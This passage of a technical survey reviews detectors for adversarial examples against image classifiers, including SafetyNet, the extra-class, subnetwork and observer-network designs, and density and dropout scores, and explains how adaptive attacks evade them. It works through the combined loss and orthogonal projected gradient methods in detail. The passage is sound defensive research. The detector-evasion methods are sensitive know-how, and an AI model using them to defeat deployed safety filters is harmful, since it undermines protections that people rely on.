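Li and Li made most of their adversarial examples with L-BFGS, the attack from Szegedy and colleagues' original work on the problem. L-BFGS looks for a small change to an image that makes the network give it a chosen wrong label. Li and Li trained on 2,000 attacked and 45,000 clean images, and tested on a held-out set of 2,000 attacked and 5,000 clean images.

The cascade averaged 83.4% accuracy on AlexNet over 20 trials, with an AUC of 0.907, and was 90.7% accurate on VGG-16. The best single layer reached 79.0% on AlexNet and 84.1% on VGG-16, so combining layers helped. If these accuracies cover the whole test set, though, a detector that labeled every image clean would score 71%.

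Li and Li trained the cascade only on L-BFGS examples, then tested it on 5,000 images produced by an evolutionary algorithm. People can't recognise anything in these images, but AlexNet labels them confidently. The cascade separated them from clean photographs with 97.3% accuracy and an AUC of 0.982. This was an easy test of generalisation, because L-BFGS examples are slightly altered photographs, whereas the evolved images' statistics differ far more from those of photographs. The evolved images also failed to fool VGG-16, so Li and Li ran this test only on AlexNet.

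DeepFool is a harder test because its changes to the image are much fainter. Li and Li trained a version of the cascade on DeepFool examples for ResNet-50 and tested it on 2,000 attacked and 2,000 clean images. The AUC was above 0.9, and the first three layers were enough to find nearly all the attacked images. For this version they also searched over kernel types and values of $C$, and a linear kernel with $C = 0.005$ did best. This is some evidence that more flexible kernels don't help with this kind of feature, although they don't report scores for the alternatives.

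They also tried to repair the images that the cascade had flagged. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square raised the network's top-five accuracy on these images from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the uncorrupted originals. A system could therefore try to recover a flagged image before rejecting it, at least if the attacker hasn't prepared for the blur.

### The retest with a stronger attack

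Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the cascade for MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained it on examples from their C&W attack, and tested it against the same attack. The first stage caught 62% of attacked MNIST digits but also flagged 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught 56% of attacked images and flagged 40% of clean ones. The full cascade flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, far too many for it to be useful as a filter.

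These last two figures should be read with caution because Carlini and Wagner describe the opposite rule, in which the cascade rejects an image if any stage flags it. Under that rule, each added stage raises the false-alarm rate. If each stage independently flags a share $f$ of clean images, $k$ stages together flag $1-(1-f)^k$ of them. The table shows how five stages would perform under each rule if each had the first stage's MNIST rates and made its errors independently.

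| Rule for combining five stages | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only if every stage flags (Li and Li) | 0.7% | 9% |
| Flag if any stage flags (Carlini and Wagner) | 90% | 99% |

Real stages share features, so their errors won't be independent, but Carlini and Wagner measured 92%, which is close to what their rule predicts. Li and Li's rule can't produce 92% at these thresholds, because a cascade that flags an image only when every stage flags it never flags more clean images than its first stage does.

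The detector performs poorly whichever rule combines the stages. With a first stage this weak, requiring every stage to flag an input would let most attacks through. Lowering the thresholds to retain 98% of the attacks, as Li and Li did on VGG-16, would bring the false alarms back. On any concave ROC curve through the measured MNIST point, the first stage would have to flag at least 58% of clean images to retain that many attacks.

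The retest changed the dataset and the network as well as the attack, so it doesn't show which change made the detector perform worse. Li and Li thought that VGG-16's extra layers helped their detector, and networks for MNIST are small. Carlini and Wagner reply that ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack than the ones they used. The choice of L-BFGS may also have made the original results look better. Li and Li preferred it to faster attacks because it fooled the networks with more than 90% confidence, and in the SafetyNet experiments, confident adversarial examples tended to be easier to detect.

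In this retest the attacker didn't know that the detector existed. Li and Li's expectation that informed attackers would struggle too is doubtful, because it rests on the claim that no gradient can pass through their statistics. A maximum has a derivative of 1 at the position with the largest value and 0 elsewhere, and training networks with max-pooling layers routinely relies on it. A percentile behaves in much the same way, and the PCA projection and SVM score are linear. So a gradient exists for nearly every image, even if each extreme or percentile passes it through only one or two positions. Under Li and Li's rule, the attacker would also need to get only one stage to classify the image as normal.

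### SafetyNet's discrete codes

SafetyNet takes its input from the network's late layers. The units there are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples activate different combinations of these units than natural images do. They compare each activation with one or more thresholds and keep only the interval it falls in. One threshold gives a binary code. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the activations $(0, 0.4, 3.1, 0.9)$ become $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. Three thresholds give a code with four levels.

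An RBF SVM then compares the code with the codes of its support vectors. For binary codes, the squared distance in the kernel is the number of units that differ. Similarity falls so quickly with this number that the SVM works almost like a lookup table of familiar codes. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the similarity of two codes is 0.37 if they differ in 2 units, 0.00005 if they differ in 20, and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ if they differ in 100.

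Lu and colleagues had two reasons to expect attackers to struggle. The first is that quantisation is a step function. Moving an activation from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. The second is that the narrow kernel is almost flat unless the code is already close to a stored example, so an attacker who gets around the quantisation still has little gradient to follow. They wrote that "this form of gradient obfuscation is quite robust", but noted that hiding gradients hadn't protected earlier networks, because attackers could use the gradient of a similar network.

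Their other argument concerns an attacker who ignores the SVM's gradient, picks the code of a clean image and searches for an adversarial image with the same code. Lu and colleagues point out that inputs with the same code can form separate regions. For example, a single unit might switch on when an input value is near 0 or near 1 and stay off in between. A search that moves in small steps can't easily cross such a gap, so they conclude that the optimisation problem is intractable.

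That conclusion goes too far. The attacker needs only one acceptable image, and many different codes may pass the SVM. Finding an ordinary adversarial example is also a non-convex problem, and standard attacks solve it routinely. Lu and colleagues say the ideal design would be one that attackers couldn't smooth, but SafetyNet's steps and kernel are both easy to replace with smoother versions.

SafetyNet also rejects images that the network classifies with low confidence. It divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the image if the ratio is above 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet. This rule is meant to catch attacks such as DeepFool, which stop as soon as the label changes and so leave the top two probabilities close together. The rule alone rejects 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of clean ImageNet images, far above the 1% false positive rate that Carlini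 and Wagner ask designers to report.

### Unseen attacks and unfamiliar images

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lu and colleagues trained the detector on one iterative attack and tested it on others. They report only a small loss of accuracy on ImageNet. When the training and test attacks were the same, the detector was about as good as the detector network of Metzen and colleagues, which reads continuous activations. On CIFAR-10 it coped better than that network when the attack changed. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because quantisation discards fine detail that differs from attack to attack. DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, especially on ImageNet, which has many neighbouring classes to switch to.

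Lu and colleagues report more exact figures for SceneProof, an application they built to demonstrate SafetyNet. Its classifier checks whether a photograph matches its depth map, as a genuine picture of a real scene should. A standard attack cut the classifier's accuracy on fake pairs from 91.8% to 33.1%. Together, two SafetyNet detectors on different layers flagged 88.9% of the fakes that the classifier accepted as real after the attack. They also flagged 12.7% of genuine, unaltered pairs.

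Lu and colleagues then tested the system on five kinds of input absent from training, all of which it should have labelled fake or rejected.

| Input | Accepted as real by the classifier | Share of those flagged | Undetected, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth map set to zero | 23.5% | 82.0% | 4.2% |
| Shrunk and enlarged again | 24.8% | 87.6% | 3.1% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 63.6% | 81.8% | 11.6% |
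| Sintel (computer-generated scenes) | 72.4% | 61.4% | 27.9% |
| Middlebury (stereo dataset) | 76.0% | 47.8% | 39.7% |

The detectors did well on damaged images and poorly on the two outside datasets, though those contain only 54 and 30 pairs. None of the five kinds of input is adversarial in the strict sense, because nobody searched for a change that would fool the classifier. The results show that SafetyNet reacts to some kinds of unfamiliar input, which is useful, but they provide little evidence about how it handles inputs that an attacker has designed to look familiar.

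### Attacks aimed at SafetyNet

Lu and colleagues attacked their own detector with searches that tried to fool the network and pass the SVM at the same time. Their main figure is the share of all attacked images that did both. Without the confidence rule, this was between 7% and 22% on CIFAR-10 and between 13% and 45% on ImageNet. The detailed CIFAR-10 results are less reassuring, because the total includes many attacks that never changed the label.

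| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Label changed | Label changed and no alarm | Share of changed labels that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 39.5% | 19.7% | 50% |
| L2 | 29.6% | 18.7% | 63% |
| Fast gradient sign | 24.8% | 6.9% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 96.2% | 22.0% | 23% |

The L2 attack succeeded on only 18.7% of images, mainly because it failed to change the label of 70% of them. When it did change the label, the detector missed most of the altered images. The attack's search probably stalled or reached a poor compromise between its two goals, and a better search might have raised the success rate considerably. This explanation fits the ImageNet results less well, because the L0, L2 and DeepFool attacks there changed the label at least 95% of the time and the detector still caught more than half of the altered images.

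Adding the confidence rule reduced the success rates to between 3% and 10% on CIFAR-10 and between 2% and 23% on ImageNet. The number of changed labels stayed the same to within rounding, which suggests that Lu and colleagues applied the rule to finished attacks without letting the attacker adapt. An attacker could adapt easily. The ratio of two class probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so a ratio below 0.25 requires a gap of more than $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the C&W attack already has a setting, $\kappa$, that enforces such a gap. The largest improvement, from 45% to 2% for DeepFool on ImageNet, is therefore the one that an informed attacker could most easily undo. However, the SVM catches more confident examples more easily, so the rule may still make attacks harder.

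### When a missing gradient looks like robustness

On SceneProof, Lu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector and a smoothed copy of it. They smoothed it by replacing the quantisation steps with sigmoids and widening the RBF kernel, which gave the attack a usable gradient. The attacker could change only the depth map. The attack made the system label 3.7% of real scenes as fake without triggering the detector, compared with 55.3% for the classifier alone.

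Another row of the same results undermines this. Images crafted on a separate ResNet, without SafetyNet's gradients, succeeded on 27.2% of real scenes. An attacker with full access could have used those images too, so full access should do at least as well. On the unprotected classifier, the direct attack did do better, at 55.3% against 40.3% for the transferred images. For fakes passed off as real, which matter more in this application, the direct attack on SafetyNet reached 16.3% and the best transferred attack 17.2%, so access to the detector again gave no advantage. Unless the transferred images contained larger changes, the direct attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

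The ascent that stalled at the origin in the four-point example is a small version of the same problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, catalogue six ways in which a gradient attack can fail even though adversarial examples are there to find, with a warning sign for each. Several of them apply directly to SafetyNet:

- A gradient of exactly zero means that some component blocks the search. Quantisation does this by design. The usual remedy runs the real component forwards but pretends, when computing the gradient, that it passes its input through unchanged.
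- An image that beats the smoothed copy but fails against the real detector shows that the copy was a poor imitation. It doesn't show that the detector is hard to beat.
- An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed. Given enough change, a photograph of a dog can become an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the network will usually label "cat" and SafetyNet will usually pass. If the search still fails, the search is at fault.

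Lu and colleagues' smoothed attack optimises a different function from the detector's actual decision function, and they acknowledge that the approximation can be poor. The remedy for zero gradients avoids that error by keeping the real quantisation in the forward pass, though the narrow kernel would still need a wider substitute for computing the gradient. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six signs appears.

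At least one outside group has tested SafetyNet against an adaptive attack. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) rebuilt it for MNIST because the original code was not public. Their network was 99.15% accurate and their detector 95.15%. The attacker could see the class scores and the detector's scores, but didn't know either model's parameters or which layer the detector used as input. An attack counted as a success only if the network misclassified the image, the confidence ratio stayed below 0.25 and the SVM did not flag the image. The attack succeeded on 98 of 100 test digits.

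The mean L2 distortion was 3.37, about the same as changing every pixel by 0.12. On an unprotected MNIST network, the same method needed 1.57. The comparison is rough because the networks may not be identical, but it suggests that SafetyNet roughly doubled the distortion needed for an attack without preventing attacks.

Hashemi and colleagues also tried two attacks that did not use the detector's scores, and these alone would have made SafetyNet look close to unbreakable. FGSM examples crafted on a substitute model never succeeded at any of four budgets from 0.2 to 0.5. Examples crafted against four other networks at once succeeded at most 17% of the time, with a mean distortion of at least 5.58 at that rate.

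Despite this result, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still describes SafetyNet as "relatively robust" to attacks that target the detector, but cautions that it may do less well on adversarial examples that lie close to ordinary images of the target class. Hashemi and colleagues obtained the 98% figure on MNIST, using a reconstruction whose quantisation thresholds they had to choose themselves. An attacker who saw only "accepted" or "rejected", without a score, would also have less information. It is not known how much distortion the same attack would need on ImageNet.

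## Neural-network detectors and attacks on classifier and detector together

SafetyNet and Li and Li's cascade both pass their features to an SVM. Three other detectors, all from 2017, use a neural network instead. One adds an extra class to the classifier, another reads the pixels with a separate network, and the third attaches a small network to one of the classifier's inner layers. All three detected simple attacks such as FGSM well. Carlini and Wagner then evaded all three. For two of them, the attack merged the classifier and detector into a single function and targeted that function. The networks were small and the results are old, but this merging does not require the detector to be a neural network, so it is relevant to SVM detectors too.

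### Three designs from 2017

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a digit classifier an eleventh class for adversarial inputs. They trained an ordinary network on MNIST and attacked its training images. They then trained a new network on a mixture of two-thirds clean digits, with their usual labels, and one-third attacked digits, all labeled as the extra class. The new network replaces the old one, so this design isn't strictly an add-on. Its accuracy on clean digits was between 98.0% and 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original network. It misclassified about 0.5% of clean digits as adversarial.

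The argument for neural-network detectors is that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the network would classify them correctly, and that a network should be able to learn the difference. A statistical test that compares batches of inputs seemed to confirm this, since it reliably distinguished attacked digits from clean ones with 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples. But the argument doesn't establish how large the difference is, or whether every attack produces the same one. When Carlini and Wagner ran the test on examples from their own attack, it found no difference with 100 digits, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

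Unlike the batch test, the extra class works on one input at a time. A network trained on FGSM caught at least 99.78% of FGSM examples with $\epsilon$ of 0.2 or more. A network trained on JSMA caught 83.76% of JSMA examples and misclassified nearly all the rest. It also caught 96.6% of FGSM examples at $\epsilon = 0.275$, but the network trained on FGSM caught only 9.63% of JSMA examples and misclassified all the others. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that includes malware, the extra class made almost no difference against FGSM but raised the average number of features JSMA had to change from 2.3 to 5.8.

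Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate binary network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. Its accuracy was about 99% or higher on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. However, it could miss attacks that differed even slightly from those in its training set. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.03$ caught 99.97% of attacks of that size and all the larger ones tested, but only 0.3% of attacks with $\epsilon = 0.01$. Training on FGSM alone did not generalize to JSMA, or vice versa, but training on a mixture of the two gave more than 99% accuracy on both.

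Gong and colleagues also tried to evade their detector with what they call a second-round attack. They used the detector's gradient to alter images that already fooled the classifier, and the detector still flagged all of them. It also flagged at least 99% of the clean images they altered in the same way. They concluded that the detector was robust, but the second round used the same family of attack as the first, so it may only have added more of the noise that the detector had learned to recognise. An attacker who keeps adjusting an image until it passes the detector would be a much harder test.

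Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector subnetwork to one layer of the classifier. The subnetwork outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. The classifier was a 32-layer ResNet with 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They froze the classifier and trained the subnetwork on 45,000 images and an adversarial copy of each. FGSM and the basic iterative method were easiest to detect from a middle layer, where the features are already fairly abstract but retain full spatial resolution. DeepFool was easier to detect from a later layer.

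They measured accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% on every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% on those that pushed it below 10%. These scores are impressive for the L-infinity attacks, which changed each colour value by at most four levels out of 255. As in Gong and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on large changes did not work well on small ones.

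On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on an iterative L2 attack with a small budget did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget was 78% accurate on the small-budget examples, so those examples did carry a detectable trace that the first detector had not learned to recognize.

Metzen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the detector. Their joint attack extends the basic iterative method by mixing two gradients at every step:

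$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}^{\epsilon}_{x}\left(x_n + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{det}})\right]\right)$$

$J_{\text{cls}}$ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, $J_{\text{det}}$ grows as the detector becomes surer that the image is clean, and $\sigma$ sets their relative weight. With $\sigma = 0.3$, a pixel moves by the full step $\alpha$ if the two gradients agree, and by only $0.4\alpha$, in the direction that increases $J_{\text{cls}}$, if they disagree. Although the attack could change each colour value by only one level out of 255, at $\sigma = 0.3$ and $0.4$ it cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to near chance. The detector's designers were thus the first to defeat it. Training a detector against an attacker that keeps adapting to it helped, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*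 (2024) later treats such training as a game between attacker and defender.

### Observer networks

Several subnetworks might be harder to fool than one. In *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020) attached four detectors to different depths of a frozen ResNet-18. Each has the same architecture as the part of the classifier that follows its attachment point, plus a final layer with two outputs. The system flags an input if at least two detectors classify it as adversarial.

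| Attack | Caught on MNIST | Caught on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| PGD | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| C&W | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 94.2% |

The false-positive rate never exceeded 0.12%. The vote also outperformed each of the four detectors alone. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the best of them caught 80.1% of C&W examples.

But the test conditions favoured the defence. Sivamani and colleagues trained the detectors separately for each attack, using the same attack settings as in the test, and left unseen attacks for future work. Their FGSM and PGD budget was 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows changes of up to 51 levels out of 255, compared with at most four for Metzen and colleagues, so the size of the changes probably explains much of the 97.5% on CIFAR-10. They describe their attacker as "semi-white box" because it knows the classifier's weights, but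 it knows nothing about the detectors, so it is a zero-knowledge attacker in the terms used above. They argue that using several detectors makes an informed attack non-trivial, but they did not test such an attack.

### One function for both goals

Grosse and colleagues' network needs no special attack. The adversarial class is one of its ordinary outputs, so an attacker can run C&W on the whole network and aim for any other class. With a separate detector, the attacker has to combine two outputs. Carlini and Wagner do this by defining a function $G$ that behaves like a classifier with one class more than the original. For the original $N$ classes, $G$ returns the classifier's logits $Z_F$ unchanged. Its score for the extra class is

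$$G_{N+1}(x) = \bigl(1 + Z_D(x)\bigr)\,\max_{1 \le k \le N} Z_{F,k}(x).$$

Here $Z_D$ is the detector's output before it becomes a probability, positive for "adversarial" and negative for "clean". Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 9. If $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra logit is $1.5 \times 9 = 13.5$, which is higher than every ordinary class's logit, so $G$ outputs "adversarial". If $Z_D$ is $-0.2$, the extra logit is $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$, and $G$ predicts the same class as the classifier. An image that $G$ puts in the attacker's target class therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector.

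The attacker can now use the C&W attack unchanged, with $G$ in place of the logits. Its loss is the highest score among all the other classes minus the score of the target class, and it cannot fall below zero when $\kappa = 0$. Four cases show how this loss accounts for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector.

| True class | Target class | Detector output | Extra logit | $G$ answers | Loss |
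|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | adversarial | 8.5 |
| 9 | 5 | −0.2 | 7.2 | true class | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.5 | 13.5 | adversarial | 4.5 |
| 5 | 9 | −0.2 | 7.2 | target class | 0 |

The loss reaches zero only for the last image, which is the only one the attacker can use. In the third row the classifier is already wrong, so the search works mainly on fooling the detector, while in the second row it works on fooling the classifier because the detector already labels the image clean.

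The construction works only if the highest logit is positive, a condition that Carlini and Wagner do not state. If the highest logit were $-2$, a detector output of 0.5 would give an extra logit of $-3$, and $G$ would pass an image that the detector flags. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, so an attacker can avoid this problem by shifting all the logits until the highest is safely above zero.

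The form of $G$ also keeps the loss on a manageable scale. The best value for C&W's constant $c$, which weights the loss against distortion, is roughly inversely proportional to the loss's gradient. If that gradient varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single $c$ works throughout. If the attacker used the detector's probability instead of $Z_D$, the gradient would depend on the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 at $Z_D = 0$ and about 0.000045 at $Z_D = 10$. A search that started at 10 would need a $c$ about 5,500 times larger at the beginning than at the boundary. The extra logit in $G$ avoids this problem because it varies in proportion to $Z_D$.

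Carlini and Wagner ran into the problem with another detector, which measures how much the network's answer varies when random units are switched off. That variation depends on probabilities. When they put the detector into $G$, it still caught 60% of the attacked images. They then dropped $G$ and averaged the usual loss over several copies of the network, each with different units switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

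### Results for each kind of attacker

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the three 2017 detectors and tested them with C&W. The distortions are mean L2 distances.

| Detector | Caught when attacker is unaware | Distortion needed, without and with detector | Success of limited-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 | 98% |
| Separate network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 and 2.31 | 98% |
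| Subnetwork, CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 and 0.227 | 84%, or 98% with more distortion |

Both MNIST detectors, which were trained on C&W examples, look excellent against an attacker unaware of them. The extra-class network missed 1.5% of the attacks but classified half of those correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the same two designs reached a 70% detection rate only with 40% false positives. Carlini and Wagner write that neither design was claimed to work on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues had reported about 99% accuracy there against FGSM.

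The subnetwork caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples but only 81% of C&W examples, with 28% false positives. By the measure Metzen and colleagues used, the C&W result is 76.5% accuracy, not far below the roughly 80% they reported for the strongest attacks. The drop therefore looks less surprising than the comparison with 99% suggests, but 80% accuracy on a balanced set was never good enough for a filter. Carlini and Wagner found the subnetwork very hard to train and reported the best version they could get. Given the training failure on ImageNet, a better version may well exist.

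A perfect-knowledge attacker beat all three detectors. On MNIST the attack succeeded every time, and the detectors raised the distortion it needed by only 10% to 13%. If the distortion were spread evenly over the image, each pixel would change by about 0.08 instead of 0.07. On CIFAR-10 the same two designs raised the distortion by less than 5%. The subnetwork raised it by 34%, but a distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is only about one level out of 255 per colour value. Metzen and colleagues' joint attack was also limited to one level, so two quite different attacks defeated the detector with changes of similar size.

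Grosse and colleagues accept in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat the extra class, but they note that these attacks take more computation. The added computation does little to deter an attacker who can prepare images in advance.

A detector may still help if the attacker doesn't have its parameters. Metzen and colleagues reasonably point out that a system often has to show users the classifier's answer but can hide the detector's output. To test whether secrecy helps, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a separate model on each half. The attacker had full access to one model and used it to craft adversarial images for the other.

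Without any defence, this attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distortion of 5.1. With the extra class in both models, the success rate was the same and the mean distortion rose only to 5.3. Both distortions are more than twice what a perfect-knowledge attacker needed. Nearly all of that extra distortion comes from not knowing the target model's parameters, a limitation an attacker would also face on an undefended network.

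In the test on the subnetwork, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and used their own copy of the detector instead. Images that barely fooled this copy also evaded the real detector 84% of the time. Raising the confidence setting $\kappa$ increased this rate to 98% and distortion by 28%. Carlini and Wagner say this test used MNIST, but the rest of their work on the subnetwork uses CIFAR-10, so one of the two may be a mistake.

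Grosse and colleagues had also run a transfer test, but reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the attacker a substitute trained on the defender's own data, yet only 2.7% of JSMA examples fooled the real network, or 6.7% when the substitute also had an extra class. The most likely reason for the difference is that C&W can push an image well past the substitute's boundary, so the image can still fool a real network whose boundary lies somewhere else, whereas JSMA stops once the label changes. A low transfer rate for a weak attack is poor evidence that keeping a detector secret protects it.

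### Alternating between the two goals

An attack that uses a weighted sum of the two losses, as Metzen and colleagues' does, may use most of its budget making an image look extremely clean to the detector while the classifier still gets it right. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The attacker has to find a weight that prevents it, and the right weight may change during the search. The maximum in $G$ gives some protection because it directs the search to whichever obstacle, the classifier or the detector, is currently larger.

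Their first remedy is to use one loss at each step instead of adding the two together, so that no step works towards a goal the image has already met. The attack follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, though, so each step can undo the last one. The second remedy removes the part of the chosen gradient that would affect the other goal. For a step on the classifier's loss $L$, with $g$ now standing for the detector's score, the direction is

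$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

If $\nabla L = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla g = (-0.8, 0.6)$, a descent step along $-\nabla L$ lowers the classifier's loss at a rate of 1 but raises the detector's score at a rate of 0.8. The dot product of the two gradients is $-0.8$, so the corrected direction is $(1,0) + 0.8 \times (-0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)$. This direction is orthogonal to $\nabla g$, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss at a rate of 0.36 without changing the detector's score.

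Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four previously unbroken detectors. In every case, the attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC to below 0.5, which means that the detector tended to score attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. One of the four, Dense Layer Analysis, closely follows Metzen and colleagues' approach by training a second classifier on the network's activations. Its designers had reported 73.9% accuracy on the attack it handled worst. Another detector plants weak spots in the network so that attacks leave a recognisable trace. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The new attack succeeded every time under the same distortion limit, with the detector set to a 5% false-positive rate.

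### The same attack on other detectors

The definition of $G$ doesn't depend on how the detector computes its score. For an SVM whose score $g$ is positive for clean inputs, the attacker sets $Z_D = -g$, or the threshold minus $g$ if the threshold isn't zero. With a highest logit of 9, an SVM score of $-0.5$ then gives an extra logit of 13.5, and a score of 0.2 gives 7.2, as before. The attacker computes the gradient with the chain rule, as in the earlier attack on kernel SVMs. Biggio and colleagues noted in 2013 that their gradient attack applies to any classifier with a differentiable score, and the combined function extends this to an SVM used as a detector for another model.

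The main practical difference between kernels is scale. A polynomial score can grow very large. The four-point detector described earlier, with $g = x_1x_2$, gives $(1,-1)$ a score of $-1$ and $(10,-10)$ a score of $-100$. At the second point the extra logit would be $101 \times 9 = 909$, and a constant $c$ chosen for this value would be far too small near the boundary. But the attacker can rescale the detector's output. Replacing $Z_D$ with $\mathrm{sign}(Z_D)\log(1+|Z_D|)$ reduces the extra logit to about 50 without moving the boundary. An attack that takes alternating steps of fixed length avoids the problem because it uses only the direction of each gradient.

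Voting doesn't prevent the attack either. The observer networks flag an image when at least two of the four detectors classify it as adversarial, so the image passes if the second-highest of their four scores is negative. That score can serve as $Z_D$ because it has a gradient almost everywhere. It is unknown whether the attack would succeed with small changes, since fooling three detectors and the classifier at once may take more distortion than fooling one detector and the classifier.

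The method needs a useful gradient from the detector, which SafetyNet's quantised codes and narrow RBF kernel don't provide. An attacker can instead substitute a smoother detector, or use the mimicry term that Biggio and colleagues suggested for scores that aren't smooth. This term pulls an input towards known legitimate examples, so it can guide the search without the detector's gradient, though they didn't test it for that purpose.

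## Density and distance scores combined by logistic regression

Some detectors compress a network's activations into a few numbers that measure how unusual an input is, and then train a very small classifier on those numbers. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j s_j)\right)}$$

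Logistic regression has a flat boundary, like a linear SVM's, and with two scores it has only three parameters to fit. Overfitting is therefore a minor concern, and detection depends almost entirely on whether attacked inputs have unusual scores. Four designs from 2017 to 2021 did well against attackers unaware of them. Density, dropout uncertainty and local intrinsic dimensionality all failed in later tests, but there is less evidence on Mahalanobis distance and ENAD.

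### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the assumption that an attack can change an image's label without making it resemble a natural image of the new class. The attacked image's activations should then lie in a sparse region among those of training images from that class. They measure this with a kernel density:

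$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the label the network gives to $x$, $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, and $\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how near a training image must be to contribute much to the density. Each term is an RBF kernel with $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$, so the density resembles an RBF SVM score in which every image in $X_t$ has the same weight. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the density rise with distance.

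Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the features of three training images lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from the input's. The terms are then 0.779, 0.368 and 0.018, and the density is 0.388. At distances 2, 2 and 3, the density is 0.012, about 32 times lower. The nearest images contribute most of the density. In the first case, the image at distance 2 contributes less than 2% of the total.

A density score can miss an attacked image that lies very close to the training images of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore add a second score based on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. They leave dropout on after training, run the network $T = 50$ times on the same input, and compute how much the output probabilities $\hat{y}_i$ vary:

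$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i \cdot \hat{y}_i - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\right) \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\right)$$

If every run gives the same probabilities, $U$ is zero. If half the runs give two classes the probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the other half give $(0.1, 0.9)$, the first term is 0.82, the second is 0.5, and $U$ is 0.32.

The density score needs only clean training images and the uncertainty score needs only a network trained with dropout, so neither formula uses attacked images. Feinman and colleagues then fit the logistic regression on attacked images from FGSM, BIM, JSMA and C&W. In their tests, the detector also had to accept images with random noise of about the same size as the attack, so it couldn't succeed by flagging every disturbed image.

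The combined detector's AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, where FGSM was the hardest attack to detect, with an AUC of 72.2%. Each score caught attacks that the other missed. When BIM continued well past the class boundary on CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher than for the clean image in only 4% of cases, probably because the network was confidently wrong in every run. But density was lower than for the clean image in 98.8% of all these cases.

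### Evading density and dropout

Carlini and Wagner tested each score separately. The density score detected their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density under their wrong class than the clean originals had under their own.

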